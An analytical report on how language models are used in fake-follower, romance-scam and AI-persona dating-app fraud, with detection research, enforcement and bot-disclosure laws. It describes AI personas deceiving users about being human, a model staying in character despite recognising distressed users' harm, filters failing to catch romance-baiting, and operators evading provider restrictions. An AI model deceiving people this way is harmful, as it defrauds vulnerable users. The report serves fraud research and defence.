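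After the Times article, Twitter closed more than a million of the fake accounts, according to the newspaper. In July 2018 it also stopped including accounts it had locked for suspicious behaviour in follower counts, which cut total followers across the site by about 6%. This probably hurt the trade more than banning individual accounts did, because it lowered the follower counts that customers had paid to raise. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2019) observed that regulators had until then worried mainly about bots in elections.

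### Accounts run by newer models

Outside researchers now have less data than they had when they studied the fox8 botnet. X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, which stopped many studies, and the public version of Botometer now returns only scores stored before that change. Yang, Varol and colleagues doubted whether the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers data, would make up for the loss.

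Some of the newer evidence comes from experiments. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue with them, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In a draft, the researchers reported that no user had said they suspected AI, and that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did. They decided not to publish the study after protests. A member of the team had checked each comment before it was posted, so the accounts were not fully automatic and would never have posted the AI refusals that exposed the fox8 botnet on Twitter.

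Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network in which some LLM agents ran an influence campaign. Agents that only knew which other accounts were on their side coordinated almost as closely as agents that had discussed and voted on a strategy. They amplified one another's posts and repeated similar messages, which are signs used by methods for detecting coordinated groups. However, the simulated agents had no reason to hide their coordination.

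In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder and colleagues expect real operators to hide their coordination. They warn that LLM agents could keep up separate identities and vary their wording and timing while working towards one goal. They recommend that platforms search continuously for coordination too unlikely to be chance. Their forecast is about politics, but a seller of followers would still leave a pattern that a propagandist might avoid, because every customer expects thousands of accounts to follow the same profile.

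## Romance scams and the use of language models in them

Romance-baiting takes far more conversation than selling followers or sending men to a webcam site for a commission, and language models can now write much of that conversation. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025, provide the best evidence of how far the models have replaced the coerced workers in Southeast Asia's scam compounds.

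Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. They accepted only people they had confirmed were physically safe, so the sample probably excludes workers still held in compounds.

### Three stages and the people who work them

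The scam begins with messages to large numbers of strangers. A worker pretends to have texted a wrong number, or approaches people from a dating or social media profile. Workers often open these profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. In the first few conversations, the worker has to learn the target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or stay suspicious. Workers ask the rest to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site's filters don't apply.

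The worker builds trust over weeks or months, writing every day, mirroring the target's interests and telling an invented life story, usually that of an attractive, self-made rich person. Following a playbook, the worker phrases small orders as concern, such as telling the target to put the phone down and eat, so that the target gets used to obeying. The worker may also invent a tragic past and describe a future together. The worker brings up investments gradually. If the target asks for a video call, the worker may use face-swapping software or a stand-in.

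Once the target trusts the persona, the worker hands the account to a senior operator, who takes the target's money through a fake investment platform. The platform is one of the cheaper parts of the business. A trafficking victim held in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, heard from a team leader that a copy with source code cost a little over $200 on the shopping site Taobao.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and figures that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 of the staff (87%) handled first contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology or managed the division. Other divisions may divide their staff differently, but 127 of the 145 insiders described a similar handover to senior staff.

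Managers enforce quotas with violence and debt. One insider described being billed for "breathing seaside air", and one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. The compounds therefore earn money from their workers as well as from scam victims, which affects whether software would be cheaper than using workers.

### ChatGPT in the compounds

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach it. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

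Most of the 34 described the same three uses. Workers had the model rewrite clumsy drafts in a chosen tone, translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, or draft a reply from the pasted chat history, then copied the result into the chat. One worker who spoke no English relied entirely on ChatGPT and thought it much better than Google Translate because it could vary the emotional tone. Fewer than 35% described trials in which a model also varied the opening greetings or helped one worker keep up several chats at once.

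No insider described a model running the whole trust-building stage, or a complete scam, without a worker. They explained that trafficked labour still cost less than access to the models. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Yisroel Mirsky, on a further reason, which is that compounds also collect ransoms for the people they hold and would lose that income if they replaced those people with software.

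However, the sample makes full automation harder to find, because an operation that had replaced its workers with software would have no trafficking survivors to describe it. The AI specialists and managers might have known of one, but they were a small part of the group. The interviews are good evidence that workers in these compounds commonly use ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that no operation is fully automated. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported that, outside the compounds, at least one network of dating apps was using thousands of AI personas by 2026.

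Scammers can also buy this help ready-made. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that its operator marketed for romance scams. The bot gave users access to several AI models and advertised one of them, Anthropic's Claude, as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent. Users could ask the bot to compliment a target, write messages for particular stages of a scam or generate images for a profile. The bot's own messages were mostly in Chinese, and it supported scams aimed at the United States, Japan and Korea.

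The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, who were its customers rather than its victims, and some may only have been curious. Anthropic, which learned of the bot from an independent researcher, gave no figures for victims or losses. The bot drafted messages for a person to send, much as ChatGPT did for the workers in the compounds.

### An experiment with 22 people

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust without a human worker. They recruited 36 volunteers through a university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and the other 32 enrolled in the study, but ten withdrew. The remaining 14 women and eight men came from 12 countries, and most had a degree. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each.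 One of the two was actually an LLM agent.

The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. Its software delayed replies, split them into short messages, added typing errors, restarted the chat after a long silence and kept summaries of earlier days. The agent and the human partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

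Participants trusted the LLM more than the human, giving it an average score of 3.78 out of 5 against 3.31, according to Greenberg. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 140 such experiments (p = 0.007). The LLM's advantage was clearest in emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher for reliability and for trust in online communication, but those differences could be due to chance.

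About ten participants (46%) installed the LLM's app, and four (18%) installed the human's. Only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. The safeguards meant to make commercial models disclose that they are AI failed throughout the study. The researchers tested newer models in 2026 and found only a partial improvement.

The trust result is fairly solid for a group this size, but the app result is less secure. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant without giving a p-value. Because every participant met both partners, the test depends on the people who did what one partner asked and refused the other. That number depends in turn on how many of the four who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's:

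| Installed both apps | Installed only the LLM's | Installed only the human's | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 18% |

By the usual 5% standard, the difference is significant only if all four installed both apps.

The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity app that, according to Greenberg, it claimed to have written. Many people would more readily try an app made by a friend, as a personal favour, than play a game. The researchers used different apps so that participants would not become suspicious. They could still have done this and removed the bias by swapping the requests for half the participants.

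The human partners were also a weaker comparison for the LLM than real scammers would have been. Greenberg describes them as experts in romance scams, but according to Gressel and colleagues they were recruited from the university and given six hours of training. They lacked a compound worker's months of practice, and nobody was threatening them. The experiment shows that an LLM can outdo beginners, but not how it would compare with an experienced scammer.

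Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM. They may have trusted it more because it wrote better or because it was always ready to talk, and the experiment does not show which. The distinction hardly matters to a criminal, since a human worker with dozens of chats cannot give each person that much attention.

Another difficulty is that ten participants withdrew. Gressel and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to lack of time or interest, but some may have left because they found the chats dull, and those who stayed may have enjoyed them most. The participants also had to keep talking for a week, whereas a real target can ignore the first message.

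Gressel and colleagues argue that their educated sample makes the threat look smaller than it is, because educated people are harder to fool. That may be true, but people in a university study have reason to think their partners are safe. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money. The comparison between partners is less affected by these problems, because both partners dealt with the same participants over the same seven days.

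### Recognising a scammer's profile

Suarez-Tangil, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud*, trained software to catch scammers, ideally before their first message. They used 14,720 ordinary profiles and 5,402 scam profiles from one dating site and its public list of scammers. The scam profiles include variants of about 3,500 originals.

The scam detector combined three classifiers, one using details such as age, occupation and marital status, another the written description, and the third software-generated captions of the photographs. Male scam profiles typically gave an age of about 50 and female ones about 30. Half of the male scam profiles listed the occupation as soldier or engineer. Scammers also claimed to be widowed far more often than real members did, probably because it attracts sympathy.

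On profiles kept back for testing, the system found 1,021 of 1,099 scam profiles (a recall of 93%) and wrongly flagged 40 of 2,874 real members. Its precision was 96% and its accuracy 97%. But more than a quarter of the test profiles were scams, a far higher share than most dating sites would expect. If 1% of a site's million profiles were scams, the system would flag about 9,300 scammers and 13,800 real people, so its precision would fall to 40%.

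When Suarez-Tangil and colleagues required two of the three classifiers to agree, the system wrongly flagged only four real members but found 83% of the scams instead of 93%. With this stricter setting, about 86% of the profiles flagged on the imaginary site would be scams. The researchers suggested that dating sites might prefer the stricter setting because members resent false accusations, while a person using the software privately might accept more false alarms.

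The system probably works less well now. Some of the strongest clues in the descriptions were signs of faulty English, such as opening with "Am" or "Im", and ChatGPT removes those errors. Clues such as occupation and marital status do not depend on grammar, but a scammer who learns of them can change those details in the profile. The data also came from a site that screened its own members, so the software learned to recognise the scammers whom the site's staff had already caught.

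*Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review of research on romance fraud, covers six papers on detecting scammers by machine learning. One of them used members' behaviour on the Chinese dating app Momo instead of what they wrote about themselves. Behaviour may be harder for scammers to disguise.

### Filters that read the messages

AI companies offer filters that developers can use to check a chatbot's messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on invented dialogues, because sending real victims' conversations to outside companies would have been unethical. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, and experts reviewed 40% of them. For comparison, the model also wrote tax scam, online shopping scam and ordinary conversations. A conversation counted as flagged if the filter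 flagged any message in it.

| Share of conversations flagged | Tax scams | Shopping scams | Romance-baiting | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found that all of them were harmless. OpenAI's filter, for example, had flagged an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate at 0% for all three filters.

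The 0% fairly reflects the filters' reasons for flagging dialogues, although OpenAI's filter flagged romance-baiting 47 times as often as ordinary chat. This difference may not be a usable warning sign, because the filter may simply be flagging flirting, which would include messages between honest couples. Gressel and colleagues did not test conversations between real couples. OpenAI and Google built their filters to catch abuse, not fraud. Meta's filter could detect a scam that included an open threat or a demand for money, but the romance-baiting dialogues contained neither.

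These scams are hard for filters to catch because the model only has to write kind messages. If a person takes over to ask for money, the AI company never sees the request. Gressel and colleagues suggest that filters should follow a conversation over weeks and look for a pattern, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to finance.

Anthropic told Greenberg that it had since added fraud detection and now tests every new model on simulated romance scams. It said Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately 97% of the time. The researchers replied that such a test probably includes the request for money, the easiest part of the scam to recognise. If it does, Anthropic's 97% and the researchers' 0% could both be right.

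### Face checks on dating apps

Stolen photographs are easier to detect than affectionate messages written to deceive. In October 2025 Match Group announced that Tinder would require new users in the United States, beginning in California, to pass a test called Face Check, which it had already introduced in several other countries. The user records a short video of their face, and software checks whether it shows a live person, whether the face matches the profile photographs and whether the same face appears on other accounts.

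Match said that where it had introduced the test, users' exposure to bad actors fell by 60% and reports of them by 40%. These are the company's own figures, but some improvement is plausible, because the test makes it harder for scammers to pass off a stranger's pictures as their own or to open many accounts with one face.

A scam compound could still pay someone to pass a dating app's check and then have its workers write the messages. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that their teams already used stand-ins and face-swapping software for video calls, though none described using either to get past a dating app's check. The check also doesn't stop scams that begin with a "wrong number" text.

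### Decoys that answer the scammers

Researchers have also used language models against scammers. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that poses as potential victims. Its 37 fictional Americans had jobs, families and hobbies, and they liked and reposted posts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky but never contacted anyone first. People reviewed each first message, approved selfies and moves to another app, and checked every conversation again after at most ten more messages from the scammer.

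In seven weeks from July 2025, 4,725 scam accounts made contact, and the system held conversations with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest lasted 46.3 days. Scammers asked to move to another app in 63% of conversations, and about a third of conversations moved to WhatsApp, where they usually ran much longer.

The results support the insiders' account of long, friendly conversations. Spokoyny and colleagues used a model to classify the scammers' methods and found attempts to be likeable in 96% of conversations but urgency or scarcity in only 7%. Scammers who brought up a cryptocurrency address or a payment account typically did so after about 70 messages. Many were also wary of traps. They asked whether the decoy was real, and in a fifth of conversations they asked for a selfie.

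A decoy is useful mainly for the information the scammer reveals, such as a payment account that a bank can close or a fake platform that an internet company can block. Only 2.9% of conversations produced a cryptocurrency address, and 3.7% produced an account on the payment service Cash App. Among conversations that moved to WhatsApp, each figure was 7.7%. The method yields few leads per conversation, but a model can hold many conversations at once.

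Decoys also waste scammers' time. The scammers sent about two messages for every one they received, so their workers spent many hours writing to decoys. They would lose less time if they automated their side, because two programs could then chat for weeks at little expense to either operator.

### Removing accounts and raiding compounds

WhatsApp said it closed more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. It also worked with OpenAI to disrupt a Cambodian centre that had used ChatGPT to write its opening texts, a use that some insiders described as a trial.

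WhatsApp closed many of the 6.8 million accounts before the scammers had used them, so the total is a poor measure of how many conversations it interrupted. The compounds also plan for losing accounts. One worker told Gressel and colleagues that the team persuaded targets to delete their dating apps as a sign of commitment, but the real reason was that the workers' own accounts would soon change. The conversation may have moved elsewhere by the time a platform removes the profile.

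Governments have put pressure on the compounds. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to parts of Myanmar just across its border, and armed groups there released about 7,000 people. That October Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand. But Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and a company that loses a building can move to another.

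The largest American case is against Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. In October 2025 prosecutors charged him with running forced-labour scam compounds and moved to confiscate 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. According to the indictment, two of the group's facilities used 1,250 phones to control about 76,000 social media accounts. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, which makes an American trial much less likely.

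In its annual report on internet crime, the FBI (2026) pledged to support a recent executive order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres. Since 2024, the bureau's Operation Level Up has also identified and warned victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, according to Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025*. But at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, largely independently of one another, according to *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony from the GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

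Raids may also encourage automation. Compounds are cheap to run but easy to find, and Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to turn to language models as enforcement makes forced labour riskier. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that the same scam could then run from a two-bedroom apartment. Fewer people would suffer in compounds, but police would lose their clearest evidence of where the scammers are. Senior operators and launderers would probably remain, since insiders considered extracting the money too important to leave to software.

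### The loss figures

Americans reported losing $1.48 billion to romance scams in 2025, 22% more than in 2024, according to the FTC (2026). The agency's announcement prints "$1.48 million", which must be a slip, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives FTC data showing losses of over $1.16 billion in the first nine months alone. The announcement also puts the loss at $2,020 per person, which must be a median, since about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million in the third quarter, an average of roughly $35,500 each. A minority of very large losses therefore makes up most of the total.

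The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $929 million in "confidence/romance" losses in 2025. KSL reports that these losses were up 38% from the year before and that people over 60 lost more than half a billion dollars of the total. The FBI also recorded $8.6 billion in investment fraud, including $7.2 billion involving cryptocurrency, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). A victim of romance-baiting could reasonably report the crime as either romance or investment fraud, so the $929 million probably leaves out much of the losses to romance-baiting.

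Adding the FTC and FBI totals together could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. The database has nearly 180 sources, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. An FTC official told the newspaper that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones.

The worldwide estimate of $75 billion since 2020 comes from researchers who traced cryptocurrency payments. Spokoyny and colleagues describe it as victims' direct losses, while Gressel and colleagues describe it as money laundered through accounts linked to scams. The second description is safer, because such accounts may also handle money from other crimes.

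None of these totals shows how much of the work was automated. The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI, and the losses in them came to $893 million across all crimes. Such complaints accounted for $19 million of the romance losses, about 2%, according to PPC Land, and $632 million of the investment fraud losses, about 7%. The FBI concluded that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. A victim who received messages translated by ChatGPT, for example, would have had no way of knowing. Some complaints may also mention AI for another reason, such as the scammer offering an "AI trading" product.

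The growth in losses is also a poor measure of language models' role in romance scams. The FTC recorded $1.3 billion in romance-scam losses in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only on 30 November of that year. The 2025 total is about 14% higher, before adjusting for inflation. The business was therefore almost its present size when people did nearly all the typing, and the later increase could also reflect more scam compounds, more reporting or a few more victims with large savings.

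## A network of dating apps staffed by AI personas in 2026

In a threat report published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic described a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but most of the profiles were characters played by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic labelled the operator GTG-15001. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's name for people it has caught misusing AI.

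Nearly all public information about the case comes from about four pages of that report. Only Anthropic could read the logs, so nobody else can repeat its counts, and the company gains from looking vigilant. It did admit some things that reflect badly on it, including how Claude answered users in distress. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), notes that Anthropic left out the studio's name, the users' ages and sex, the sums they lost, and whether anyone had gone to the police. Anthropic also gave no figure for the studio's revenue.

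### Coins, gig workers and Claude

About three in four profiles in a user's feed were Claude personas, and the rest were real people whom the studio had hired. The feed did not show which were which. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and a user who ran out had to buy more with coins sold in the app. Ashley Madison's engagers could stop writing once a man had paid, but this studio's income depended on users continuing to message, so it needed software that could keep a conversation going.

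The studio controlled Claude through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that users do not see. Anthropic found that the studio had instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Anthropic did not list the stages, but they probably served the same purpose as a scam compound's playbook, which keeps many conversations moving in the same direction without a manager reading them all. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and recorded which users had begun to suspect a bot.

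The hired people joined by invitation. When a user matched with one of them, a small model from another AI company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one to send it. The worker's choice took priority over any reply that Claude was preparing. The studio paid workers for each message, each video call and each time they followed a user back on social media. Workers could withdraw their earnings above a low threshold.

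Anthropic published none of the conversations. The title of a 2026 report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, *‘They did actually feel real’*, suggests the personas were convincing. ICIJ (2026), a journalists' consortium, gives a fuller account of a paying user's experience, but with a different operator, the Social Discovery Group, which used human models. The user, Maria, discovered that her relationship with "Dan" was a facade. After she ended it, she was deceived twice more by profiles using the images of two other models, "one costly click at a time".

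### Why the studio hired real people

Users who suspect a bot often ask for a video call, and Claude could not appear on camera. If every profile in an app had made excuses, users would soon have concluded that the profiles were bots. Some calls succeeded because the feed also included real people.

A rough estimate assumes that each match has an independent one-in-four chance of being a hired worker who agrees to a video call. A user who asks *n* matches for a call then has a 1 − 0.75ⁿ chance of seeing at least one on camera, which is 58% for three matches, 76% for five and 90% for eight. A careful user who tested several matches would therefore probably meet a real person, and might then trust the rest of the app.

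林 (2026) points out in *AI交友App詐騙*, a Taiwanese consumer article, that a successful video call proves only that a human took part in that call. The user still does not know who writes the messages between calls, whether the person on the screen earns money from them, or whether that person wants a relationship.

It is unclear whether a worker could also take over a conversation that a persona had started. 虎嗅's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, interprets the report to mean that Claude handled the long stretches of chat and a person stepped in when the user had doubts. Anthropic's description partly supports this, since the software played pre-recorded "video" when no real person was available. But the instruction to deflect calls would make little sense if a worker were always available. Perhaps the studio provided a worker only for some users, such as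 those its software had marked as suspicious.

Claude did most of the trust-building, and the studio paid people only for the few minutes when a human was needed.

### How many typists the personas replaced

Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages over two weeks in April 2026, sent by more than 4,700 personas to at least 25,000 people.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 2,360,000 ÷ 14 | About 169,000, or two every second |
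| Messages per user | 2,360,000 ÷ 25,000 | At most about 94, or 7 a day |
| Messages per persona | 2,360,000 ÷ 4,700 | At most about 500, or 36 a day |

The last two results are upper limits because Anthropic's counts of users and personas are minimums. They are also averages. Some users must have left after a greeting, while others exchanged hundreds of messages. The total appears to cover only what Claude wrote. If it also includes the users' messages, Claude wrote perhaps half as much. The workers' messages are not in the total because another company's model drafted them.

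Thirty-six messages a day is no more than a talkative person might send, so a dating app that checked for inhuman writing speed would probably not have flagged these personas. In any case, the studio owned the apps.

To estimate how many typists would have been needed, divide the messages sent each day by the number one person can send in a shift:

typists = messages per day ÷ (messages per hour × hours per shift).

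The table assumes eight-hour shifts and the same amount of traffic at every hour. The typing speeds are assumptions too, not measurements.

| Way of working | Messages per hour | Typists needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| Considered replies, one every two minutes | 30 | About 700 |
| Short replies, one a minute | 60 | About 350 |
| Very short replies, two a minute | 120 | About 175 |
| Tapping a suggested reply, four a minute | 240 | About 90 |

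One short reply a minute seems a reasonable pace for a typist who has to read each user's last message and remember who that user is. At that pace the studio would have needed about 350 typists, compared with about 260 who handled first contact and trust-building in the Myanmar compound division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. Giving everyone one day off a week raises the number to about 410. The number would be higher still if American users wrote mostly in the evening, because the studio would have to staff for the busiest hours.

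But a company that paid typists would not have sent all these messages, because every conversation would have cost it wages. At an illustrative wage of $20 a day, 350 typists would have cost $98,000 over the two weeks. To cover that, the studio would have had to earn an average of almost $4 per user, counting those who never bought coins. Software let the studio keep chatting with people who might never pay.

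The 25,000 figure counts people who chatted, as 林 notes, and nobody has published how many of them paid. The studio's spending on Claude is also unknown. Compound insiders said forced labour still cost less than access to the models, so either could be cheaper for other operators, but this studio evidently thought the models worth buying.

The studio still hired people. If each worker had one profile, and the 3-to-1 ratio in the feed matched the number of profiles, it would have hired about 1,600 people, more than any estimate of the number of typists. The true number may be much smaller, because the apps could have shown the same workers to many users. Most would have worked part-time. The studio saved money by paying people by the task, and only for some of the conversation.

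### Why a single conversation looked harmless

Anthropic examined a sample of the exchanges and found that Claude answered in character in effectively all of them. The system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where customers know the character is invented. A man writing to a fictional girlfriend and one who believes the woman is real may send the same messages and get the same answers. The fraud lay in the advertising, the coin sales and the user's mistaken belief, none of which Claude could see.

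Filters that check one message or one conversation at a time are therefore a poor defence, as they were in Gressel and colleagues' tests on romance-baiting. The personas might never have had to ask for money, since the app charged users itself.

Anthropic's claim that the deception was invisible from inside any exchange is slightly too generous to its own safeguards, because the prompt told Claude never to disclose that it was automated. An honest companion app might give the same instruction to keep its character in role, so the instruction alone proves little, but a provider could treat it as a reason to check how the customer advertises the service.

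Some conversations also contained warning signs that the model could recognize without knowing about the business. In a small number of the sampled cases, including some in which users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. Anthropic did not say how many. A better-trained model could have dropped the role in those exchanges, even if it could not detect the fraud.

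The fraud became clear only from the studio's activity as a whole, which included thousands of personas, more than 20 variants of the same app, and developer documentation about getting the apps through store review. Anthropic probably saw this documentation because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps. If the studio had written its code with another company's model, Anthropic would have had much less evidence beyond the role-play.

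The studio had divided its work among several AI companies. The small model from another provider suggested replies, scored how attractive faces were, and moderated photos and voice recordings. A third model edited the profile pictures. The companies behind those models may have seen the requests as routine for a dating service.

It also obtained Claude through resellers, which pass customers' requests through changing accounts and so bypass Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic found many throwaway organisations, each of which could look like a small, separate customer. A provider has to connect these accounts before it can notice that one operator is sending 169,000 messages a day, a problem the fox8 bots on Twitter also posed. Anthropic often closes such accounts under its general measures against account abuse, so it can stop an operation without learning what it was for.

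OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar network, apparently run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and left other work to an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the network's accounts.

Anthropic saw no new technique in GTG-15001. It compared the dating apps with the Telegram bot for romance scammers that Anthropic (2025) had exposed the year before, but judged them a far larger operation. The personas did not need Anthropic's most capable systems, since the scam cases in the report involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This matters for detection because an operator can run a good enough downloadable model on its own computers, where no AI company can read the logs.

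### What happened after the discovery

Anthropic banned the accounts and organisations it had linked to the studio, including employees' accounts. It did not date the bans, but the report covers activity Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, so they happened by then. The two weeks in April are only a sample of the operation, and the personas could have written to many more people over its whole life.

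A ban ends an operator's access to the model but leaves it with its apps, its workers and its customers' coin balances. The studio already used models from several AI companies and could have tried to replace Claude with another model. Anthropic therefore sent its findings to the others so that they could act too. It also gave Apple and Google the identities the studio used to publish its apps, and details of how the studio had built them to pass store review.

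It also published ten brand names, among them GRACECHAT and LOVIA. Some, such as HAVEN and LUMA, are common words or names that unrelated apps may use, so 林 advises anyone in a dispute to record the developer's name and the store page as well as the app's name. Customers may have to ask different companies for refunds, because the studio sent some payments to outside processors. For the same reason, Apple and Google could not calculate the studio's total income from their own sales records.

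Neither the studio, Apple, Google nor any regulator seems to have responded publicly. KSL asked Robert Bohls, who heads the FBI's Salt Lake City office, about scams of this kind. He called them "schemes, frankly, anyone can fall for" and urged victims to report their losses, but KSL mentioned no investigation of the studio.

On the facts Anthropic reported, the FTC would have a strong case for deception. The studio claimed that its service was fully human, but three quarters of the profiles were not, and most people would care about the difference before buying coins. The FTC has pursued the English firm JDI Dating, so it has acted against a foreign dating company before. But JDI's lawyers already held the settlement money, and an American court would find it much harder to collect from a studio in China.

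Apple is changing its rules for this type of app, though apparently not because of this case. Dating apps and AI companions that offer romantic or sexual interaction will need an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Developers have to declare what their apps contain. The rating may keep children away from these apps, but it won't help adults distinguish apps full of real people from apps full of AI personas, because both would receive the same rating.

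## Laws that require bots to say they are bots

California, Utah, Maine and the European Union have each passed a law requiring whoever runs an automated system to tell people that it is not human. The laws' conditions differ so much that the same dating bot could break some of them and comply with others.

### California's bot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* became law in September 2018 and took effect on 1 July 2019. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* calls it the first American regulation of its kind. According to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, the drafters partly wanted to stop bots from interfering in elections, but the law also applies to bots used for selling.

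The ban is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. A prosecutor has to prove all of these points:

- Someone used a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
- They intended to mislead that person about the bot's "artificial identity".
- They did it to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- They wanted to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

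An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot contacts.

California's bot disclosure law covers only accounts where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code § 17940*, 2018). The law sets no percentage, so it is unclear how much a worker would have to type before the account no longer counted as a bot.

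*Disclosure Requirements*, an online compliance guide, tells operators to check whether they are on a platform with at least 10 million monthly American users. This appears to be a mistake. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", but the ban applies to anything "online", regardless of size, so it covers small dating sites too. The guide also explains that the state enforces the ban through its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and local prosecutors seek up to $2,500 per violation.

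The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have rewritten the definitions and the ban, but a committee held it back that August. A separate California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable user could mistake a chatbot that can sustain a relationship for a human, its operator must tell users that it is a bot. A violation does not require intent, and an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

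### Utah and Maine

In Utah, a company that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it when the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Members of licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked if the interaction is high-risk.

Utah's rule helps people who already suspect they are talking to a bot. GTG-15001, the studio behind the 2026 dating apps, had software that recorded which users were suspicious. Under Utah's rule, those users could have demanded an honest answer, but users who never suspected a bot would have learned nothing. It is also uncertain whether a half-joking "you're not a bot, are you?" would be clear enough to require an honest answer.

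The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) protects a company from enforcement over disclosure if its AI makes clear, at the outset and throughout the interaction, that it is AI or not human. The state's definition of generative AI covers only systems that produce unscripted output, so a program that sends prewritten greetings falls outside it.

Maine's law took effect in September 2025 and covers more kinds of bot. The *Maine Revised Statutes* (Maine Legislature, 2025) forbid a business to use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human, unless it gives clear and conspicuous notice. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent, and a business could break the law with a script as simple as JDI Dating's.

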